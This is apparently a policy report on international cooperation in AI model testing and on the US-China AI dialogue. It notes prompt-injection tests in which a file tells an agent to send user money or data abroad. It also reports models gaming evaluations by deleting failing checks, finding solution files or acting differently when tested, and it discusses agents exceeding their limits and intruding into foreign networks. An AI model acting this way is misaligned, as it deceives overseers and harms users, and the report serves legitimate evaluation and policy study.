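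Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked its work. They found grading errors in several languages, especially ones with less training data such as Telugu and Farsi, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). In Malay, Kiswahili and some other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions, which a careless grader could mistake for a refusal. In Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi, the models avoided a blunt "no" when refusing, which Vij and colleagues attribute to politeness. A program that searched for phrases like "I can't help" could miss those refusals.

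The third test dealt with AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each language. Some directly requested something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user made a harmless request, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. The agents used simulated tools, so they couldn't do real damage.

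One agent passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the other 23 per cent, whereas the best results in the earlier chat test were about 99 per cent. Not every failure involved harm, because on some tasks an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. The pass rate therefore reflects both dangerous behaviour and incompetence, and a more capable agent might make fewer mistakes but cause more harm.

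Grading was also harder than in the chat test. The two grading models' grades differed from those of human graders in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the language, and were usually too lenient. When a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, the grading models classed the request as harmless. The human graders also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

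Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking part on two open models, changing one setting at a time. Doubling the models' text budget from 2.5 million tokens (words and word fragments) barely helped, and repeating the exercises mattered more. In 45 of the 79 easier exercises, one model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others, so the result of a single attempt would have depended partly on luck. Attempts beyond the fifth added little certainty, so stopping at five could halve the cost of later tests.

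These lessons may not last as models improve. The network's 2026 guide refers testers to British research in which larger budgets did raise success rates on hacking tasks.

### What the members advise

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping the questions for the final score separate from those used to improve the instructions given to the model. Suppose a tester tries 20 equally good versions of the instructions on 100 questions, and the model gets half the questions right on average. If luck affects each version separately, the best one will probably score nearly 60. The tester might report that score, but the model would get only about 50 on 100 new questions.

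The members suggest using a few questions for early experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for improving the instructions and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. They describe these percentages as only a rule of thumb, and the split works best with long tests. A test of 100 questions leaves about 25 for the final score, so a model whose true level is 50 per cent could easily score anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent.

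They also recommend scoring every model by the same rules but sometimes giving them different instructions. If a government wants to know whether any of five models could help someone attack a hospital, testers should write the best instructions they can for each one. If it is buying a chatbot for its tax office, it would learn more by giving each model the questions that taxpayers ask.

Finally, testers should read the transcripts, because a high average can hide cheating. A model may look up the answers online, delete a check it is failing or find a solution file left in the test environment. It may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. In the 2025 fraud test, one agent produced fake personal data, and its output included a note that such "simulations" should be used responsibly. The members advise testers to report such remarks alongside the score, but a model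 can also detect a test without mentioning it.

Much of this would be familiar to an experienced tester, and the members still disagree or are unsure about harder questions. At their San Diego meeting in December 2025, they left open whether a test should start from a theory of how a weakness could lead to real harm, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The guide is probably most valuable to countries with new institutes and small staffs. AISI explains that France's institute advises their testers to start with quick tests and go deeper only where the result could change a decision.

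### Why the network changed its name

When the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, the UK government said the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. American politics probably explains much of the change. The Trump administration had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. About a year later, it also removed "safety" from the name of a related industry consortium, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the American aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

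Other members didn't follow. Australia, for example, has set up a new AI Safety Institute, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. The new name may therefore reflect a concession to keep Washington involved more than a loss of interest in safety among all ten members.

The work has also become narrower. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the founders promised to develop shared approaches to interpreting safety test results. The 2026 guide leaves out interpretation. Two governments that follow it should get similar scores for a model, but they could still disagree about whether those scores are alarming.

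### Has anyone acted on the results?

The institutes found two problems that would have been hard to find alone. They found the maths scoring fault because their scores disagreed, and the grading errors because members had people who knew the languages. One well-funded institute could have done the work on hacking settings, so cooperation there mainly divided the labour.

The institutes also changed their own methods. After the first test, they agreed on hacking prompts and software in advance, which saved time when they compared results. For the third test, they used two grading models instead of one and kept the models' verdicts off the human graders' main worksheets so that the verdicts wouldn't influence the graders.

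Joint testing has had much less visible effect outside the institutes. Neither the network's summaries of the first two tests nor its 2026 guide names a developer that changed a model, or a regulator that changed a rule, because of a joint test. The network warned against treating the second test's results as a sign that a model was unsafe or fit for release. The full report names the two models but doesn't show which one got which score, so a customer couldn't use it to choose between them.

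The tests are most likely to affect regulation in the EU. Its AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models and also helped run the hacking tests, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes. The EU's code of practice requires evaluations that others can reproduce and that reflect real conditions, and the network's guide recommends the same. A developer that follows the guide should therefore find it easier to satisfy European officials. However, the guide cites the code, so the regulator seems to have influenced the network here, rather than the reverse.

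Britain's own work has attracted more attention than the joint tests. In April 2026 its institute showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and many other countries wanted to learn from the evaluation, according to the technology secretary, Liz Kendall (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). The joint tests may be most useful as practice. If ten institutes trust each other's methods, one can test a new frontier model and the other nine can act on the result.

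### What members keep to themselves

Canada's guide lists the network's institutes among the trusted bodies that may see sensitive findings (ISED), but governments may share the most sensitive ones in smaller groups. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting where appropriate, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, so the network's other six members would not see those reports. A smaller group makes leaks less likely, but Kenya or South Korea might never hear about a weakness in a model that its hospitals use.

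The institutes have been much more open with their basic tests. They put the prompts from the second test on a public website, where attackers could study them. This probably did little harm, because the two models were open-weight and anyone could already remove their safeguards. It may have done more harm to the tests, because developers can now train on prompts that took nine members months to prepare.

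### Depending on companies and on Washington

So far the network has mostly tested models that anyone can download, which avoids the problem of access. An institute needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased frontier model. Microsoft, Google and xAI voluntarily agreed in May 2026 to let the American and British institutes test their models before release, and Microsoft plans to share testing methods through the network (ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*).

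Britain's early access to American AI models proved fragile in September, when Anthropic gave no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. Later that month Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from Britain's AI testing institute until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute had not lost all access, since it had tested another new model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, before its release.

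By October the British institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Britain has one of the strongest institutes in the network and a close alliance with Washington, and members with neither can expect less access.

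An agreement announced in Paris on 9 November might help governments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and four other companies supported independent assessments, with non-sensitive results going into a public directory. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the agreement has no timetable or penalties. The directory would help smaller institutes see how a model performed, but it would omit the findings that matter most for security.

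Although China is not in the network, members can still test many Chinese models without asking because the models are open-weight. But members can't learn from Chinese testers' findings, and they have no routine way to tell those testers about faults in their methods. The network also seems unlikely to invite China while the United States wants it to counter authoritarian influence, so the American and Chinese governments would have to discuss testing directly. China is easier to include in shared assessments of published research, because nobody has to hand over a model.

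### Who writes the shared assessments?

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a British summit in 2023, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the writing. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. China nominated an adviser for the first edition. The advisers comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in, so a government can refuse to endorse a finding but can't remove it.

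The UN's climate panel, by contrast, has governments approve its summaries line by line, and one determined country can delay a sentence. Line-by-line approval makes the text harder for governments to disown later, but it can also weaken the text.

The UN's AI panel is closer to the safety report than to the climate panel. Governments chose its members, but its terms give them no vote on its findings. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. China and Russia voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington says the members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations.

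The panel's scientists can probably keep a finding out, because the panel includes only findings with broad consensus. This requirement protects the panel from accusations of bias, which matters when its readers include both the US and Chinese governments. It also makes the panel slow to recognise new dangers, since the first evidence usually comes from a few studies that other scientists haven't yet checked.

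Events in the summer of 2026 show how the panel's reports can lag behind new threats. The panel published its report on 1 July and warned that safeguards couldn't keep pace with AI's growing abilities (United Nations (2026)). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by AI agents fifteen days later, but the panel's first full report isn't due until 2027. A government that wanted to protect its websites from such agents in August therefore needed a warning from a company or another institute.

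Shared assessments are more useful for slower decisions, such as whether to set up an institute or which risks a new law should cover. A ministry with two AI specialists can't read thousands of papers, and it may distrust a summary from an American company or a rival government. It has more reason to trust a summary that scientists from every region have agreed on. This benefit is hard to measure because ministries rarely record which report changed their minds.

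Bengio leads the safety report and also co-chairs the UN panel, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). That should make it easier to avoid contradictions and duplicated work, but agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it would be if separate people had led them.

In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes linking the UN panel with the testing network. The institutes could give the panel comparable test results, including results in languages that companies neglect. Basic results would be easy to share, but findings about hacking or weapons would be much harder, because the institutes already hesitate to share them with each other and the panel writes for all 193 UN members. The US government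 would also have to let its institute help a panel that it voted against.

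## Can the United States and China share AI safety knowledge?

Sharing is hardest between the United States and China, because each has the computing power to turn what it learns into a stronger frontier model and each sees the other as its main rival. The two governments could probably exchange incident notices and agree on definitions without helping each other build better models, but exchanging methods for testing dangerous abilities would be riskier. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but by early December they had published almost nothing about how it would work.

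### Why rivals cooperate at all

Rivals sometimes cooperate because neither can control a danger alone, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* For example, the United States and China have agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency. Rivals may also cooperate to prevent a misunderstanding that could start a war, or to split the cost of a project that neither can afford alone.

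American and Chinese scientists already work together more than scientists from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main foreign partner in American AI safety research, though Americans still write most of their safety papers without a foreign co-author. Companies have also shared a great deal of knowledge. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI research worldwide.

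The two governments have done much less. Their leaders first discussed AI at a summit in 2023. Officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the leaders agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### Four ways that cooperation can go wrong

Bucknall and colleagues looked for the kinds of technical safety research that rivals could do together at the least risk. They considered four dangers:

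- **Advancing the frontier.** Joint safety research might make the strongest models in the world even stronger. This could happen without changing who is ahead.
- **Helping a rival catch up.** One side might gain more than the other. If American engineers showed Chinese colleagues how they run tests on thousands of chips, the best American model would be no stronger, but its lead might shrink.
- **Exposing sensitive information.** Safety research can touch on other secrets. To estimate how much damage an AI hacker could do to a power grid, researchers need to know the grid's weaknesses.
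- **Giving openings for harm.** A partner could hide a back door (a secret way in) in shared software, or use shared computers for something dangerous.

They then compared four areas of research. Verification mechanisms are methods for checking claims about AI, such as a developer's claim about how much computing power it used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, including definitions of what counts as an incident. Infrastructure is the software and computers that safety researchers use. Evaluations are tests of AI systems.

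| Area | Advancing the frontier | Helping a rival catch up | Exposing sensitive information | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely for most methods | Unlikely if both sides already know the facts they are checking | Inspectors might learn about chips and security systems | A back door could let one side fake compliance |
| Protocols | Very unlikely, since they write down existing knowledge | Minimal | Low if they avoid national security topics | Little direct harm, but states may bend standards to suit themselves |
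| Infrastructure | Possible, because general tools have many uses | Possible, but partners might notice | High if it builds on national systems, low for basic test software | Misuse of shared computers, back doors |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect, as developers chase higher scores | A real risk from elicitation methods and tests of dangerous abilities | High for hacking, low for bias or false claims | Low for shared questions, higher for joint tests of a model |

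Bucknall and colleagues judged cooperation on verification and protocols less challenging than cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't advise governments to avoid the harder areas. They compared only the risks and left the benefits for later research. Their judgements rest on reasoning and a few historical examples, since nobody has measured how much knowledge leaks through such cooperation.

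### Checking a claim without learning a secret

If the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power used to train any one model, they would need a way to check that both complied, and they could design it together.

The design work would be unlikely to advance the frontier, because a meter for computing power doesn't make a model better. Some other kinds of verification might advance it. For example, formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification, could reveal something about the system that its developers didn't know, but current methods don't work on large language models.

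The checks would also do little to help a rival catch up if they covered only facts both sides had agreed to disclose. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over and photograph their territory, but only with sensors of fixed resolution. A meter in a data centre could similarly report the total computing power used without revealing what the chips were calculating.

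Exposing sensitive information is a bigger problem. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips could also see how its owners protect it, and engineers who build a meter into a chip may need to know how the chip works. Some proposals avoid this by using a separate device that doesn't depend on the chip's design.

Finally, one side could hide a back door in the meter that makes it report a false total. The two governments could reduce this risk by publishing the design and paying anyone who finds a fault. Publication might also help attackers look for faults, but both governments would have strong reasons to fix them.

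Designing verification meters together is useful because neither country is likely to trust a meter that the other built alone. However, the two countries haven't agreed on any limit that a meter could check. Verification is one of the safer subjects for joint research, but the research has little immediate use, though it might make governments more willing to accept a limit later.

Protocols have a similar weakness because neither side learns much from them. They are safe to discuss because they mostly record what both sides already know. Their main value is that both sides would use the same words for the same things. Politics can also get in the way. Bucknall and colleagues say that world trade rules, which favour international standards, have helped China justify imposing standards that its own companies pushed through the UN's telecommunications agency. But they consider such misuse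 the exception.

### Talking without handing over technology

RAND, which prefers non-technical talks with China, suggests several subjects besides incident reporting:

- risk management frameworks, which set out how an organisation should find and reduce risks
- "red lines", meaning abilities or behaviour that should cause greater concern
- "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises certain safeguards if its model reaches a certain ability
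- lessons from setting up and running an AI safety institute

The United States might learn more than it gives away in these talks. RAND reported in January 2025 that all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea. China could explain which reports had been useful and which had only created paperwork, without either side revealing how to build a model.

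RAND argues that even meetings that repeat points of agreement are worthwhile, because experts get to know each other before they need each other's help. It also argues that China's lack of an official national safety institute at the time was no obstacle, since several Chinese institutions were doing similar work. But it warns that even non-technical talks could encourage riskier use of AI.

Bucknall and colleagues agree with RAND about incident reporting and risk management. They disagree about whether technical work on verification is worth the risk, although two of the Bucknall study's 22 authors work at RAND. Ding's nuclear cases support doing some technical work, because it can build trust.

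### The dialogue in 2026

President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The first session took place in the United States in September, shortly before the leaders met again in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The two sides discussed the risks and public benefits of AI, and agreed on a channel for major AI emergencies and a second session before the end of the year. Bessent called the meeting on trade and AI "very successful" (CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026)).

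The AI session was part of the regular trade talks, as China's commerce ministry explained in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This helps because Bessent and He already meet often and can speak for their governments. But they mainly negotiate tariffs, and a trade dispute could stop the AI talks too. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

At the Washington summit, the leaders approved the incident channel and the dialogue. The White House said the next session would take place by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and China's foreign ministry also named November. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

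On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange testing practices and ways of keeping people in charge of the technology. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports the speech, adds that the direct channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents.

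Bucknall and colleagues consider testing one of the harder areas, so the details of Bessent's plan matter a great deal. If the two governments exchange general advice, they are in effect writing a protocol, and the risk is low. Such advice could cover how to tell whether test questions have leaked into a model's training data, how to test models in several languages, or how to check whether models make false claims.

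Elicitation methods are more sensitive. American testers used the instruction to "think step by step" in the network's first joint test, and Bucknall and colleagues note that developers have built it into some reasoning models. A new technique of this kind could help a rival's models as soon as an American tester explained it. Sharing tests of dangerous abilities carries a different risk, because a developer trying to build a model that can design weapons could use the scores to measure its progress.

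Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. China's account was more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

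The agreement may go further than the 2024 pledge, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is vague. It is unclear whether a commander must confirm each strike or can approve a whole operation. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards, but admitted they hadn't defined them (*Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*).

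### Did the November session happen?

UDN reported that the second session of the dialogue was due on 27 November and that the two teams had been settling the agenda and participants in person and online. As of early December, there seemed to be no public report that the session had taken place or produced anything. The governments may have met without announcing it, or the session may have been delayed. Either way, the exchange of testing practices that Bessent described remains a plan.

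Three days before the planned date, Gilad Abiri argued in an opinion piece for the Chinese business magazine Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). That would go further than exchanging test methods, because each government would have to consider what it requires of its own companies. Washington is unlikely to accept common rules soon. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI (Interfax-Ukraine, *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*).

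### What should set off an alert?

The incident channel could start work before the harder talks on testing make progress. But ten days before the planned session, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements didn't specify what would set off an alert, who would staff the channel or what would happen next. Bucknall and colleagues say any reporting standard has to specify which types of incident count, how serious they must be, and who should receive which information.

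The threshold for sending an alert affects whether anyone reads the alerts. Suppose American and Chinese developers together find 300 cases a year of an AI agent exceeding its permitted limits. Twelve of those agents get into a computer in the other country, and two of the twelve get into the systems of a hospital, bank, power company or government.

| Rule for sending an alert | Alerts a year | Likely problem |
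|---|---|---|
| Any agent that exceeds its limits | 300 | Staff get about six a week, mostly irrelevant to them, and may miss the urgent ones |
| An agent gets into any computer in the other country | 12 | Some are trivial |
| An agent gets into an essential service in the other country | 2 | Misses a fault that has so far hit only small companies |
| Proven serious harm in the other country | Perhaps none | Proof arrives too late |

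These numbers are invented, but they show why the two middle rules are the most promising. The governments could combine them by requiring an alert within a day for cases affecting essential services and a short monthly list of the other cross-border cases. They could share domestic near misses once a year, because these are useful to learn from but not urgent.

A good threshold also depends on facts that a company knows on the first day. A developer can usually tell quickly that its agent has entered a foreign network, but it may need weeks to learn what the agent read or why it went there. The sender could therefore mark an early alert as unconfirmed and correct it later, much as Arnold and Llerena suggest for domestic reports.

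Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash (The Straits Times). An agent that accidentally breaks into a foreign network is the easiest case to cover. A government would be reluctant to report a stolen model, since it might suspect the country receiving the report. It may take days to learn whether AI caused a market crash.

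Spying also complicates alerts between the two governments, because neither will report its own deliberate hacking and either could falsely claim that an agent acted by itself. An alert is more believable if it arrives before the victim complains and includes records of what the agent did. Researchers are working on audits whose results outsiders can check, but these methods are not yet well developed.

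### What else the channel needs

A government can only pass on what it knows, so a working channel depends on companies reporting quickly to their own governments. A hotline wouldn't have shortened OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare break-in unless OpenAI had also had to tell Washington at once. The United States and China now both tell companies to report incidents, but their rules would still need to cover the same events.

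The channel also needs staff who can act on a message. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so an alert sent in the middle of one side's working day arrives in the middle of the other's night. Whoever receives it has to understand the technical details, reach the owners of the affected network and ask the sender to stop the agent. Bessent and He can settle disputes about the channel, but they can't do this work. The two sides could test the channel with drills before a real emergency.

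Too much detail in an alert could also do harm. If an American agent enters a Chinese hospital's network through an unknown software flaw, a full account of the break-in would tell Chinese intelligence how to use the same flaw elsewhere. A short alert could instead give:

- the affected system
- the time of the intrusion
- the accounts and internet addresses that the agent used
- whether the agent is still active
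- the name of someone to contact

The hospital could use these facts to find and remove the agent. The full explanation could wait until the software's maker had fixed the flaw, although Chinese investigators might work it out from the hospital's records.

The two governments would also have to agree on what the recipient may do with an alert. If Beijing could use an alert to prosecute the company, or could announce the alert on television, American developers would press Washington to say as little as possible. Promises not to publish an alert without consent or treat it as an admission of guilt would help. But victims of a break-in would still have to be told about it.

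A short alert such as "This was our agent, it was an accident and we have stopped it" might prevent retaliation in a crisis, but it wouldn't teach another laboratory how to avoid the same mistake. For that, the two governments would also need to share accounts of what went wrong after the danger had passed.

### Low trust, secrecy and the American lead

Sceptics can point to an earlier hotline between the two countries, which Beijing suspended in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. They agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Either country could also stop using an AI channel during a political crisis, when a mistaken accusation would be most dangerous.

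That is a good reason for the agreement to require that alerts continue when other contacts stop, though neither government could be sure the other would comply. Military officials from both sides met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, so the two countries are at least trying to repair the older channels. The researcher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that an AI hotline would still be an improvement. Without one, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an AI agent in its infrastructure wasn't part of a deliberate attack.

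A more serious objection is that governments and companies have an incentive to conceal intrusions. An alert embarrasses the sender and may show the other side what the sender's models can do, so there is a strong reason to keep quiet if the intrusion is unlikely to come to light. But if the victim will probably find the intruder anyway, silence is dangerous, because the victim may blame the other country's government. The channel will therefore probably work best for intrusions that are easy to notice, and miss many of the others.

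Washington also wants to keep its lead. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent's department directed and wrote that rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China may well doubt Washington's goodwill when it proposes safety talks while trying to slow China's AI industry.

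However, competition doesn't rule out every kind of sharing. An incident alert doesn't reveal how to train a model, so Washington can send one and still restrict chip exports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve the talks. On that view, the talks could become harder to defend in Washington if China caught up, although in some race models a leader has more reason to offer a deal when its rival is close. Chan also thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

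Others expect the two governments to begin with easier subjects. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said that trade in farm products was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results could build trust (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Comparable first steps in AI would be a shared definition of an incident and a list of people to call. The leaders could announce both at the G20 summit in December without giving away any technology.
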